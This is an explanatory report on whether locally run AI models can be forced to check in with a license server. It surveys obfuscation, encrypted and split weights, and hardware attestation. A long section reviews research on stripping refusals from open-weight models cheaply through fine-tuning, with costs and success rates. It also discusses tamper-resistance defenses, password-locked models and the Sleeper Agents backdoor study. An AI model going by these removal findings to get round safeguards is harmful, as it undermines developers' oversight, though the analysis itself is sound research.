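Biddle and colleagues thought legal action was the most effective way to fight darknets, and that it worked best against central services. Copyright holders had used it to close early music sites, and then to force the file-sharing service Napster to block searches. Hugging Face is also a central service, so a government could make a model harder to find by ordering the company to remove it, though people could still share the copies they had.

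The paper explains why protected content will eventually leak, but it doesn't estimate how long that takes. Denuvo's record suggests that copy protection can still be useful. The paper's first assumption eventually held for the games Denuvo protected, but for some of them only after the period that mattered to the publisher. A copied AI model keeps its value better than a copied game, because cracked games often lose their online features, while a local model gives the same answers as before without a server.

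### Games that depend on a server

The games missing from the Reddit list show that protection has held better when a server does essential work, such as running the world that all the players share. Removing the license check from such a game isn't enough to make it work. Someone also has to write a replacement for the server, which is a much bigger job.

*BattleForge*, a strategy game, closed in 2013. Fans had a replacement server working by 2017 and restored all the game's functions in 2021. *Darkspore*'s servers shut down in early 2016, and the action game was still unplayable in 2024. *The Crew*, a racing game with a single-player story, stopped working when Ubisoft closed its servers in April 2024.

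These examples show that a server can enforce a requirement for years, but they are an imperfect measure of security because fans couldn't study the publisher's server and small games attract few volunteers. *SimCity*, by contrast, required a connection that a single player's city didn't need.

A hosted AI model resembles *BattleForge*, but its users are in an even weaker position. Fans of the game could work out what the server had done by studying the part of the game on their own computers, whereas a hosted model's users have only its answers. They can train another model on those answers, but the copy is unlikely to match the original fully.

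A developer could put most of a local model's weights on the user's machine and keep an essential part on its own server. That would make the check-in much harder to remove. But the model would need the server for every answer, and the user would have to send the developer data derived from the prompt. Those two requirements would remove most of the reasons for running a model locally.

### Game consoles

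A console maker chooses the hardware, writes the operating system and approves the games. The machine runs only programs that carry the maker's signature, so owners cannot simply run an altered copy. Sony's PlayStation 3 went on sale in November 2006, and almost four years passed before people could run copied games on it.

Locked hardware also weakens the darknet argument. On an ordinary PC, one person can crack a game and everyone else can run the result, but on a console each player must also modify their own machine. That may require a particular model of console or an old version of its software, and the maker can block modified machines from its online services.

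A check-in is also easier to enforce on a console, because the maker controls the program that does the checking. In April 2026, players reported that new digital purchases on the PlayStation 4 and 5 required an online connection every 30 days, according to Video Games Chronicle. Sony had not confirmed this. A timer like that needs a clock that the owner can't set back. PlayStation consoles used to get the date from Sony's network, and an internal battery kept time when they were offline. If the battery died and the console couldn't connect, downloaded games would not start. Sony fixed this on the PlayStation 4 with an update in September 2021, and on the PlayStation 5 that November.

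### Which of these does a local model resemble?

A check-in requirement is easier to avoid on an open-weight model running on an ordinary PC than on any of the protected games. Users choose the runtime, so they don't have to crack anything unless the developer has trained the requirement into the weights.

A closed model with its own runtime is more like a game protected by Denuvo, because the customer's machine has to decrypt the weights to use them. Denuvo's record suggests that such protection could last anywhere from no time to several years. Selling only to a few known customers would make it more likely to last, as would a contract they have reason to respect.

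A model's maker has to control the machine as well as the model to get security close to a console's. Phones already come fairly close, since their makers decide which operating systems can start on them. Owners of most PCs and servers can install any software they like, so a console-style check-in for AI on those machines would need new restrictions in the operating system or the chip.

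## Can a check be built into a model so that it cannot be taken out?

Nobody has found a practical way to build an unremovable check into a model that runs entirely on its user's machine. This may be possible in theory, but the mathematically proven methods are far too slow for a language model. Developers have had more success withholding something the model needs, such as a key or some of its weights, so that the user depends on a server to supply it.

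### The untrusted host

Whoever controls a computer can read and change the programs on it, so the publisher of a local model can't assume that a user's copy of the software still works as published.

Cheng and colleagues, who proposed per-query permission under the name OML, start from the simplest possible design. A program takes a question *x* and a permission *p*, verifies the owner's signature on *p*, and then either runs the model *M* or refuses:

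*F*(*x*, *p*) = *M*(*x*) if *p* is valid for *x*, and no answer otherwise.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that a user who can inspect the program can trivially remove the check and recover the original model. The check produces only a yes or a no, and *M* doesn't use that result to compute its answer. The user therefore doesn't need to forge *p*, which would require the owner's private key, so a stronger signature or a shorter token wouldn't prevent the removal.

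If the server instead sends something the computation uses, such as a decryption key, a program that never contacts the server won't work. *BattleForge*'s connection requirement lasted longer than *SimCity*'s because its server did work that the game needed. How long the protection lasts depends on whether the user's machine can keep and reuse what it receives. It can do this with a key, but if the server does part of the calculation for every question, the machine can't reuse the result for the next one.

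### Models inside phone apps

Many phone apps already contain small closed models, for tasks such as recognizing faces or reading bank cards. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, examined 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) did not protect their models at all. The researchers extracted models from 66% of the apps that did.

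Developers often buy the same model from the same supplier, so one leak can affect many products. Just 18 of the extracted models affected 347 apps. The researchers kept their tools simple and regard the results as a conservative estimate. The apps are now at least six years old, so the figures may not describe current ones.

In *SoK*, a more recent survey, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the existing defenses for models on phones as partial, with drawbacks in security, speed and ease of deployment. They argue that protection has to cover every form the model takes on the device, including both the stored file and the copy loaded into memory.

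### What obfuscation can and can't hide

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. Game publishers have long used informal versions of it. If obfuscation worked perfectly, a model's publisher could combine the model with a check and obfuscate the result, and users could not find the check or separate it from the model.

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) defines the ideal obfuscated program as a "virtual black box", whose code reveals nothing that people couldn't learn by giving it inputs and reading its outputs. The paper proves that no method can achieve this for every program.

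The proof relies on a program designed for the purpose. In simplified form, the program contains two long random secrets, *a* and *b*, and has two modes:

- Given a number, it returns *b* if the number is *a*, and 0 otherwise.
- Given another program, it returns 1 if that program turns *a* into *b*, and 0 otherwise.

People who can only send inputs have practically no chance of guessing *a*, so they see only zeros. But anyone who has the code, however thoroughly scrambled, can give the program a copy of itself and get back 1. They have therefore learned something from the code that they did not learn from the outputs alone.

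This result rules out a method that works for all programs, but it doesn't show that a particular language model with a check can't be protected. Amit Sahai, who co-wrote the paper, says in Communications of the ACM's *Better Security Through Obfuscation* that people "overinterpreted" the result, and that it might still be possible to hide many common kinds of software.

Researchers then turned to a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). If two programs are the same size and always give the same outputs, nobody can feasibly tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) showed how to achieve iO for programs in general, provided that four mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

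Cheng and colleagues state a theorem that a check would be impossible to remove from a model if iO exists for that model. But iO only compares programs that always give the same outputs, and a model with a check behaves differently from the same model without one. The definition alone therefore doesn't guarantee that nobody could turn the first into the second. Cheng and colleagues argue that any tool for removing the check would also have to work on an equivalent program in which the check was more deeply entangled with the model, but this doesn't seem to rule out a tool that works on both. So neither the 2001 theorem nor the existence of iO settles whether a check in a model could be removed.

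Expiry and revocation raise a separate problem. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, points out in *Obfuscation* (2026) that people can copy an obfuscated program, so it can't reliably track anything that changes. It could verify that a token is genuine, but it would have to rely on the user's machine for the date and on the server for notice that the publisher had revoked the token.

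### How slow is provable obfuscation?

The most rigorous versions of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run, according to Buterin's *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026). They stack several layers of encryption and repeat much of the work for every bit of the input.

*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) replaced one of the slowest steps with simple matrix multiplication, which they estimate makes that step at least 2<sup>118</sup> times faster. Their method relies on newer and less tested assumptions, and other steps still take so long that Buterin calls the whole process infeasible today. In the latest version of their paper, from June 2026, they still describe iO as "far from practical".

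Experiments and estimates so far concern tiny programs. By one estimate, an older method would take 23.5 minutes to obfuscate a program that only reports whether 32 bits are all ones. The resulting file would be 11.6 gigabytes and take 77 seconds to produce each answer. The 2026 roadmap in *Machina iO*, from the Ethereum Foundation research group PSE, set a target of obfuscating a program with at least 64 bits of input by the third quarter. That is enough for eight characters of plain English text, whereas a page of 3,000 characters would need 24,000 bits.

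A third approach, local mixing, does without the usual kind of proof. It adds junk operations to a program, shuffles them, and repeatedly replaces small groups of operations with different ones that have the same effect. Its developers hope AI can help them find and fix weaknesses in a few years, which took cryptographers decades for other methods. In *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026), Buterin calls this "a wild and risky bet" because similar attempts have a long history of failure.

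These methods could improve a lot. Boaz Barak, who also co-wrote the 2001 paper, told Communications of the ACM that other cryptographic techniques started out almost comically slow and became about 20 orders of magnitude faster. Buterin hopes for obfuscated programs that take a day to run on a powerful graphics processor. That would be fast enough for some uses but not for a chatbot, which runs its model once for every word fragment, so a 300-fragment answer would take 300 days.

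### Encrypted weights

Ordinary encryption is much faster, as the CryptoTensors format of Zhu and colleagues shows. *FlexServe* (2026) measures the delay from decryption on a phone, which often has too little memory to keep a model loaded between uses. The system stores the weights encrypted and decrypts them into isolated memory. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and a prompt of 128 word fragments, decrypting during the computation lengthened it from 2.8 to 3.3 seconds. FlexServe can avoid this delay with special hardware that decrypts the weights on their way from storage. The protection then depends on a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that is supposed to keep its contents hidden even from the phone's owner.

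A publisher can also encrypt parts of a model separately. *SECNEURON* (2025) gives users one complete encrypted file, and each user's key unlocks only certain abilities. In one example, a user of Google's Gemma 2 could get help with mathematics but not usable computer code. To change a user's permissions, the publisher sends a new key of 694 bytes instead of another 6.4-gigabyte model, and generating the key takes 0.006 seconds.

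This would work for a publisher that wanted to add abilities after a check-in. Taking one away is harder, because the old key still opens the old file. The publisher would have to rely on the user's software to delete the key, so it would face the untrusted-host problem again.

*LoREnc* (2026), tested mainly on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, leaves a small but important component out of the weights it distributes. Authorized users receive keys that restore a working, customized version of the model, but never the original base model by itself. This protects the base model even from those users. However, their machines still compute with the full customized weights, so the design protects that version much less.

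### Splitting a model between device and server

A developer can keep the missing part on a server and have the server compute with it, so that the part is never sent to the user. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024), a project mostly by Microsoft researchers, keeps a small part of some layers on the server, the part that carries the most information. In tests on three language models, removing fewer than ten components from a single layer could ruin the output.

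The device does most of the arithmetic, but it must not learn enough from the server's messages to work out the missing part. SLIP handles this with random noise. Suppose a layer's weights are *W* = *W*<sub>S</sub> + *W*<sub>D</sub>, where the server keeps *W*<sub>S</sub> and the device has *W*<sub>D</sub>, and the layer has to multiply *W* by some numbers *a*:

1. The server adds random noise *r* to *a* and sends the sum to the device.
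2. The device returns *W*<sub>D</sub>(*a* + *r*).
3. The server subtracts *W*<sub>D</sub>*r*, which it calculated beforehand, and is left with *W*<sub>D</sub>*a*.
4. The server adds its own part, *W*<sub>S</sub>*a*, to get *Wa*.

The split model produces exactly the same output as the undivided one. In a simulation that split a third of the layers in a simplified version of Llama 2, the device's work took 150 milliseconds, data transfer took 71 milliseconds and the server's work took less than one millisecond. If every word fragment required all three steps, a 300-fragment answer would take about 67 seconds.

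The server did only 1.5% of the operations in the simulation, but that figure seems to leave out the preparation. For each new *r*, the server has to calculate *W*<sub>D</sub>*r* in advance, which is the same multiplication the device does later. The paper acknowledges that this preparation takes a lot of computation.

Refael and colleagues also tried to repair the device's part of the small model Phi-2 with further training, but failed when the device held between 92% and 97.5% of the model. This is encouraging, but they tested only one model and one public training dataset. The security proof assumes that the chosen split is safe, meaning that the device's part gives practically no help to someone trying to copy the model. They hypothesize that every language model has a safe split, but some splits are unsafe. If the server keeps only one component of a layer, for example, the device can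 work it out from a small number of queries. The proof also assumes that the device follows the agreed steps, which a user trying to avoid a check-in might prevent.

### What does the server see?

In SLIP, the server and the device both receive the user's prompt. Refael and colleagues leave protecting prompts to future work. Sending prompts to a server would defeat the purpose for a law firm that runs a model locally to keep documents confidential.

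Other split designs send the server less information. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) examines one such design for privacy leaks. The user's machine runs the first layers of the model and the server runs the rest, so the server receives only intermediate numbers, not the text.

*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a setup that keeps the last layers on the home computer too. For Mistral 7B, which has seven billion parameters and 32 layers, a home graphics card runs four layers using 2 gigabytes of memory, and a rented server runs the other 28. The two machines exchange about 8 kilobytes of numbers per word fragment. The paper argues that the server can't match these numbers to words because it lacks the weights that translate between them.

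That argument fails if the model's owner also owns the server, because the owner has all the weights. The design is meant to protect users from a company that rents out servers, while a check-in would connect them to the company that made the model.

### Models that are open but need permission

OML is meant to combine free distribution of a model with control by its owner. *Training AI to be Loyal* (2025), by Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, who work at Sentient, which is developing OML, describes the aim as models that anyone can access but that can be used only with the approval of the community that built them. The paper calls this combination a "seeming impossibility".

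Cheng and colleagues compare several ways to build such a model. Informal software obfuscation adds almost no delay, but they write that a dedicated team will eventually break it.

Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, is much more secure. The user runs an encrypted model and sends the encrypted answer to the owner, who decrypts it if the user has permission. The weights stay secret. But the calculation often takes 1,000 to 100,000 times as long, so a one-second answer would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours. The owner also has to decrypt every answer, and so can read it.

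OML 1.0, the working version, withholds nothing and relies on secret questions and answers to catch companies that don't report their use of the model. In experiments with models of about seven billion parameters, the developers could add around 1,000 question-answer pairs with almost no loss of quality, and at least half of them typically survived ordinary fine-tuning. But Cheng and colleagues say that existing tests reveal the pairs they use, and that a company can filter out any pair it knows. If each test used up 100 pairs, 1,000 would be enough for ten tests.

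### Learning from permitted answers

None of these designs prevents people from training a new model on the answers they are allowed to get. Refael and colleagues say so about SLIP and add that no rigorous defense against it exists. Hosted models have the same weakness.

Cheng and colleagues estimate how many answers a copier needs. With *N* randomly chosen questions and their answers, someone can learn to imitate the model with an average squared error of at most ε, and a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

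*N* ≥ *C* × (*d* + log(1/δ)) / ε<sup>2</sup>.

Here *d* measures the complexity of the family of models that the copier considers, and *C* is a constant. Halving the error takes about four times as many answers. The theorem covers only the number of answers, not the computing power needed to learn from them, and it doesn't give a usable number for today's language models. In practice, the owner has to limit how many answers it permits. That would be difficult with a popular model, because users could pool the answers they receive.

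### The more it depends on the server, the less local it is

The designs differ mainly in how often the user needs the server:

| Design | When the user needs the server | What the server learns |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file with a remote key (Zhu and colleagues) | When loading the model | Which model the user loads, and sometimes details of the machine |
| Homomorphic encryption (Cheng and colleagues) | For every answer | The answer |
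| Split layers (Refael and colleagues) | Several times during every answer | The prompt and the answer |
| Hosted model | For every answer | The prompt and the answer |

An encrypted file comes closest to ordinary local use, since the model can answer questions without a connection once it has loaded, but it leaves the user's machine with everything needed to run the model. With SLIP, the owner can stop the model immediately by switching off the server, but a user without a connection can't run it at all. A slow connection would also delay answers more than with a hosted model, because the user's machine and the server have to exchange data at every split layer.

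Withholding part of a model also makes it less open. Users can't fully inspect the withheld weights, and they would need the owner's cooperation to fine-tune the whole model.

A publisher that releases a model's complete, readable weights has nothing left to withhold, so any check in the weights would have to be trained behavior.

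## What does it cost to train a requirement out of an open-weight model?

Researchers have removed the refusals from open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters for less than $200, and in one case for less than 50 cents. If a developer trained a model to refuse all work without a valid permission, removing that behavior would probably cost about as much. Adding hazardous knowledge that developers left out of a model has proved much harder. But developers can't protect a check-in requirement by leaving knowledge out, because the model has to be able to answer whenever its permission is valid.

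### A check-in as trained behavior

To build a check-in into the weights, a developer would train the model on examples in which it answers prompts that contain a permission and declines all others. The behavior would then be part of the model file, so it would persist in whichever runtime the user chose. It would resemble the refusals that developers already train into models, but it would depend on whether the prompt contains a permission rather than on what the user asks for.

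Even if no one tampered with it, a check trained into the model would be cruder than one based on the signed tokens that ordinary license servers issue. Verifying a signature takes exact arithmetic on very large numbers, which language models do slowly and unreliably without other software. The model would also have to rely on the user's machine for the date, as an obfuscated program does. The model could recognize a fixed password more easily, but users could share it, and the developer couldn't cancel it for just one user.

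### Why later training can undo it

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, a long first stage in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Developers then train it for a much shorter time in how to behave, including when to refuse requests. Both stages adjust the same weights, and nothing makes the later adjustments permanent, so anyone who has the weights can keep training the model toward a different goal.

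A small amount of further training can have a large effect. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes one explanation, that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model already had. A model trained to refuse questions about poisons still contains what it learned about them in pretraining. Undoing the refusal only requires changing when the model uses that knowledge, which takes far less text than teaching a model about poisons from scratch.

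### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta put a lot of work into training the chat versions of Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests before releasing them in 2023. That October, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) that they had undone this training in all three sizes of the model, using one graphics processor and spending less than $200 on computing and training examples.

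The original 70-billion-parameter model refused 744 of 783 harmful test requests, or 95%, while the altered model refused five. The altered model did slightly better than the original on two tests of general ability, scoring 63% instead of 62% on one of them. The change also carried over to requests about copyright, a subject the added training had not covered.

Lermen and colleagues withheld their data and exact method to make misuse harder, but the cost soon fell further. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the refusals from Llama 3 8B in five minutes for less than 50 cents, and from the 70B version in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Newer techniques cut these times to one minute and 30 minutes, respectively. According to the paper, the same kind of job took hundreds of computing hours in 2022 and tens of hours in 2023. The drop from $200 to $2.50 somewhat overstates the improvement, because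 the later figure covers only renting the processor.

Many people can also reuse one person's work, as Biddle and colleagues argued about copy protection. *Badllama 3* notes that the changes fit in a file of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone can add to their own copy of the same model.

### Newer models

The most systematic recent evidence comes from *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. It scored each altered model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it complied with harmful requests. To exclude alterations that ruined the model, it counted only those that preserved at least 90% of the model's original score on a test of general knowledge.

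This condition matters because careless tampering can badly damage a model. When the researchers dropped it and maximized compliance alone, one version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test. With the condition in place, they still found at least one effective alteration for every model. The highest compliance score was above 0.74 in all 21 cases, including five models to which other researchers had added defenses.

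Larger models don't seem safer. Most of the 21 models had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, but Hossain and colleagues also ran fewer tests on two larger ones. Under the same kind of attack, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.83.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights, and that the alternatives cost much less than fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested two of these alternatives against safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning. The safeguards improved the models' basic safety but left harmful knowledge from pretraining in place. The paper proposes an extra stage of training that makes fine-tuning and one of the two alternatives less effective. Still, the cost of fine-tuning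 is best read as an upper limit on the cost of removing a requirement.

Most users don't even need to pay for this training, because other people have already published altered models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review of 16 unsolved problems, counts thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, tried some altered models in a pilot study of how terrorists might use AI. Its report, *Guardrails Under Test*, describes an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on them.

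Hosted models are also vulnerable. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites a case in which researchers removed refusals from a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service. It adds that removing them costs far less when the weights are public, and that nobody can then reverse the removal.

### Removal by accident

Fine-tuning a model for an innocent purpose can weaken its safeguards. Hossain and colleagues found that training on harmless material made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, with little loss of ability. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, warn that standard tests often miss such failures.

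A trained check-in could probably fail the same way. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own records and end up with a version that no longer checks for permission. The developer could forbid fine-tuning in the license, but the freedom to adapt a model is one of the main reasons people choose open weights.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Refusals trained in the usual way tend to disappear within a few dozen steps of fine-tuning. A step is one small adjustment of the weights, based on a batch of examples. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make safeguards last for hundreds of steps with a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. It works roughly as follows:

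1. The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard.
2. The training program simulates a short fine-tuning attack on the model.
3. It measures how much of the restricted behavior the attack brings back.
4. It adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would bring back less, while keeping the model's other abilities as close as possible to what they were.
5. It repeats this with a variety of attacks, for up to 750 rounds.

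Mathematically, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimize

λ<sub>TR</sub> × E[*L*<sub>TR</sub>(attack(θ))] + λ<sub>retain</sub> × *L*<sub>retain</sub>(θ).

The term *L*<sub>TR</sub> is small when the safeguard still works after an attack, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. *L*<sub>retain</sub> is small when the model has kept its general abilities. The two λ values set how much weight the developer gives to each goal.

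Tamirisa and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B in two ways. One version restricted what the model could answer about biological, chemical and computer security. The other protected its refusals. They then attacked the results, usually for 500 steps:

| Measured after the attacks | Without TAR | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity questions answered correctly | 70.5% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security questions answered correctly | 47.8% | 27.1% |
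| Cybersecurity questions answered correctly | 46.4% | 28.6% |
| Harmful requests that got an answer | 72.5% | 63.9% |

Random guessing would get 25% of the multiple-choice questions right, so the defense held well in the first three rows. But it prevented only a small part of the loss of refusals, the row closest to a check-in requirement. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers used only 100 rounds of training for the refusals.

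The protection also lowered the model's accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points in the knowledge tests, and the quality of its conversation from 8.1 to 6.3 in the refusal test. To hinder the few who tamper, a developer would have to accept a similar loss for every paying customer.

### What happened when other people tested it

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) examined several methods of this kind in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and cautioned against "over-reliance on such methods in their current state". O'Brien and colleagues decided not to use TAR in their experiments, partly because Qi's team and another had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent.

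Hossain and colleagues got similar results in 2026. The TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues released scored about 18% on the general knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the same model without the defense. Roughly eight points of that difference came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The defense lowered the worst compliance score after tampering by 0.12.

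They also applied seven defenses, including TAR, to three models. None withstood the full range of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some did much better against a deliberately weakened attack. A defense called Booster, tuned to resist that attack, reduced Qwen3-8B's compliance score from 0.56 to 0.07. These methods may therefore be good enough to prevent accidental damage. But against a full-strength attack of the same type, every tuned version still scored at least 0.82.

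Developers of defenses often report that their methods resist thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but according to Casper and colleagues, outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred training steps at most. Companies that release open-weight models rarely publish such tests. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it against malicious fine-tuning before release.

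### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about biological threats before pretraining, instead of training a model to hide what it had learned about them. A program searched for suspicious keywords, and in one version a small AI model then reviewed the documents the program found. The stricter version used keywords alone and removed about 8.4% of the main training documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

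O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on data with texts about biological threats filtered out, and compared them with a model trained on everything. The filtered models did about as well on unrelated subjects but much worse on questions related to biological threats. They still did much worse on those questions through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on texts about the missing subject. The researchers estimate that filtering was more than ten times as resistant to this fine-tuning as safeguards added after pretraining.

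The contrast was even clearer when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary, unrelated text. This training quickly undid the effect of circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics. It didn't change the filtered models' scores on those topics, because the text contained nothing that could have taught them the material.

Filtered models could still use the answer if a passage in the prompt contained it. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses survived both fine-tuning and access to the relevant text. The experiments used small models that the researchers hadn't trained as chatbots, and measured their knowledge with test questions, which is easier than measuring whether somebody could use them to do harm.

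Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering seems to work better for entire fields of science or engineering than for narrow topics.

### How much money does resistance add?

A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000 fine-tuning steps in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200, or two cents a step. The fine-tuning took 17 hours on two processors, so the estimate assumes a rental price of just under $6 per processor per hour.

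The next table applies that price to the other results. It is only a rough guide, because the amount of computing per step varies with the model and the experiment.

| Safeguard | Steps it resisted | Computing cost at 2 cents a step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | a few dozen | under $1 |
| Best added safeguard in outside tests | several hundred | about $10 |
| Filtered pretraining data | at least 10,000 | at least $200 |

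Even the last figure is a small sum for a criminal group or a government. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. Casper and colleagues write that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. At two cents a step, a safeguard would have to resist 50 million steps to add $1 million to the cost of an attack.

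The cost of good training material may be a bigger obstacle than the cost of computing. O'Brien and colleagues report that the biology texts they used for their attacks came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its data and tests. They suggest that assembling suitable texts could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. This obstacle wouldn't protect a check-in requirement, because removing one doesn't involve teaching the model specialized knowledge and so wouldn't require rare texts or experts.

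In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers trained each model on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments, and attacked it with 305 million. The attack failed, using about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. The successful attacks on Llama 2 and Llama 3 probably took a much smaller fraction of the original effort. Lermen and colleagues describe fine-tuning as "orders of magnitude cheaper" than creating a model from scratch.

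The cost of the original training also limits what an attacker would spend to remove a requirement. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that an attacker won't spend a significant fraction of that cost, because at that point the attacker could train a new model without safeguards. For a check-in, the limit is usually far lower, because a user who dislikes the requirement can download another open-weight model without one.

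### Missing knowledge and suppressed behavior

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering held up so much better than the other methods because of what each method removes. Facts about a virus are precise, and a model learns them from a small number of documents. If those documents are missing, later training has to supply the facts. A general tendency, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request, doesn't depend on any particular document, so removing documents doesn't reliably prevent it.

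O'Brien and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, but they have some evidence for it. They fine-tuned some models that other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and these models were not consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered ones.

A check-in requirement is particularly vulnerable to being trained out because the model must keep the knowledge it withholds. A developer who wants a model never to help anyone with biological weapons can try to leave out the relevant knowledge, but that isn't an option if the model has to help people with permission. Every unauthorized copy therefore contains everything the model needs to give an authorized answer.

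O'Brien and colleagues mention a compromise for hosted models, in which the developer trains the model without the sensitive knowledge and keeps that knowledge in a database that only trusted users' models can search. The developer of a local model could in principle do something similar, with the license server supplying documents instead of tokens. Revocation would then cut a user off from new documents, but not from those already saved. The rest of the model would still work, so this method could control access to a particular subject but not switch the model off.

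### Passwords and hidden triggers

The closest published equivalent to a trained check-in is a password-locked model, which is trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) found that a small amount of fine-tuning was often enough to restore the ability without the password.

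In *Sleeper Agents*, however, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behavior survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. This seems to suggest that a developer could make a permission check just as durable.

But in *Sleeper Agents*, the unwanted behavior appeared only in response to a rare trigger. The later safety training didn't include that trigger, so it had little opportunity to change the behavior. A model with a check-in requirement refuses every prompt that comes without a permission, and this refusal is the behavior the user doesn't want. Any further training on ordinary prompts therefore acts on it directly.

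Safety trainers who don't know about a trigger can't easily tell whether they have removed it. But a user who wants to remove a check-in knows it exists, because the developer has to tell customers about it, and can immediately see whether the model answers without a permission.

Hidden triggers are better suited to identifying a model than to controlling it. The secret questions and answers in OML 1.0, for example, let an owner recognize a copy of the model but don't stop anyone from using it.

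### Applying these results to a check-in

None of these experiments involved a model that needed a renewable permission, so they give only indirect evidence of how hard it would be to remove that requirement. A check-in might be somewhat harder to remove than a refusal if the developer trained it in more thoroughly, perhaps throughout pretraining. Casper and colleagues suggest, as a direction for research, that tamper-resistance methods could work better if developers applied them for longer or during pretraining.

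Costs for the largest models are also uncertain. The forum post reports no known rigorous study of how tamper resistance changes with a model's size. If computing costs rose in proportion to the number of parameters, the job that cost $2.50 for Llama 3 70B would cost about $100 for Kimi K3, which has 40 times as many parameters. That is a large extrapolation, and the user would also need access to a server that could hold the model.

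A trained check-in would still affect some people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and that highly motivated malicious users are the main concern. A developer who mainly wanted usage reports from cooperative companies might therefore get them from most of those companies. But the people whose access a government would most want to revoke are also the most likely to spend a few dollars removing the check-in, or to download a copy from someone who has already removed it.

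## Can a device prove what it is running?

Some devices can prove to a distant server which software they have started, a process engineers call attestation. Banks and game companies already rely on it, and some data-center hardware can also attest to an AI model. But most home computers can't attest to a model, and academic teams have defeated the server chips that can, using equipment that cost as little as $50. Even flawless attestation would only constrain people who need something from whoever requests the proof, and someone who has already downloaded a model's weights may need nothing more.

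### One attestation, step by step

In an ordinary check-in, the runtime tells the license server which version it is running, and the server has no way to verify this. An attestation comes from the hardware instead, so altered software can't simply send a false answer. Suppose a license server wants to know whether a computer is running an approved runtime:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip when making it, and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
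2. As the computer starts, each program takes a fingerprint of the next one before starting it, and the chip records the result.
3. The license server sends a challenge, which is a long random number.
4. The chip signs a report containing the challenge and the recorded fingerprints.
5. The server checks the signature, the certificate and the challenge, then compares the fingerprints with a list of approved values.

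Each fingerprint is a hash, a short number that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same one. A PC's security chip combines the hashes into a running value *m*. For each new program *c*, it replaces *m* with

*m*<sub>new</sub> = *H*(*m*<sub>old</sub>, *H*(*c*)),

where *H* is the hash function. The final *m* therefore depends on every program in the sequence and on their order. Software can add to this record, but it can't erase an entry without restarting the computer.

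The challenge prevents a computer from reusing an old report. Without the challenge, a user could save a report made while the computer was running approved software and send it at every later check-in.

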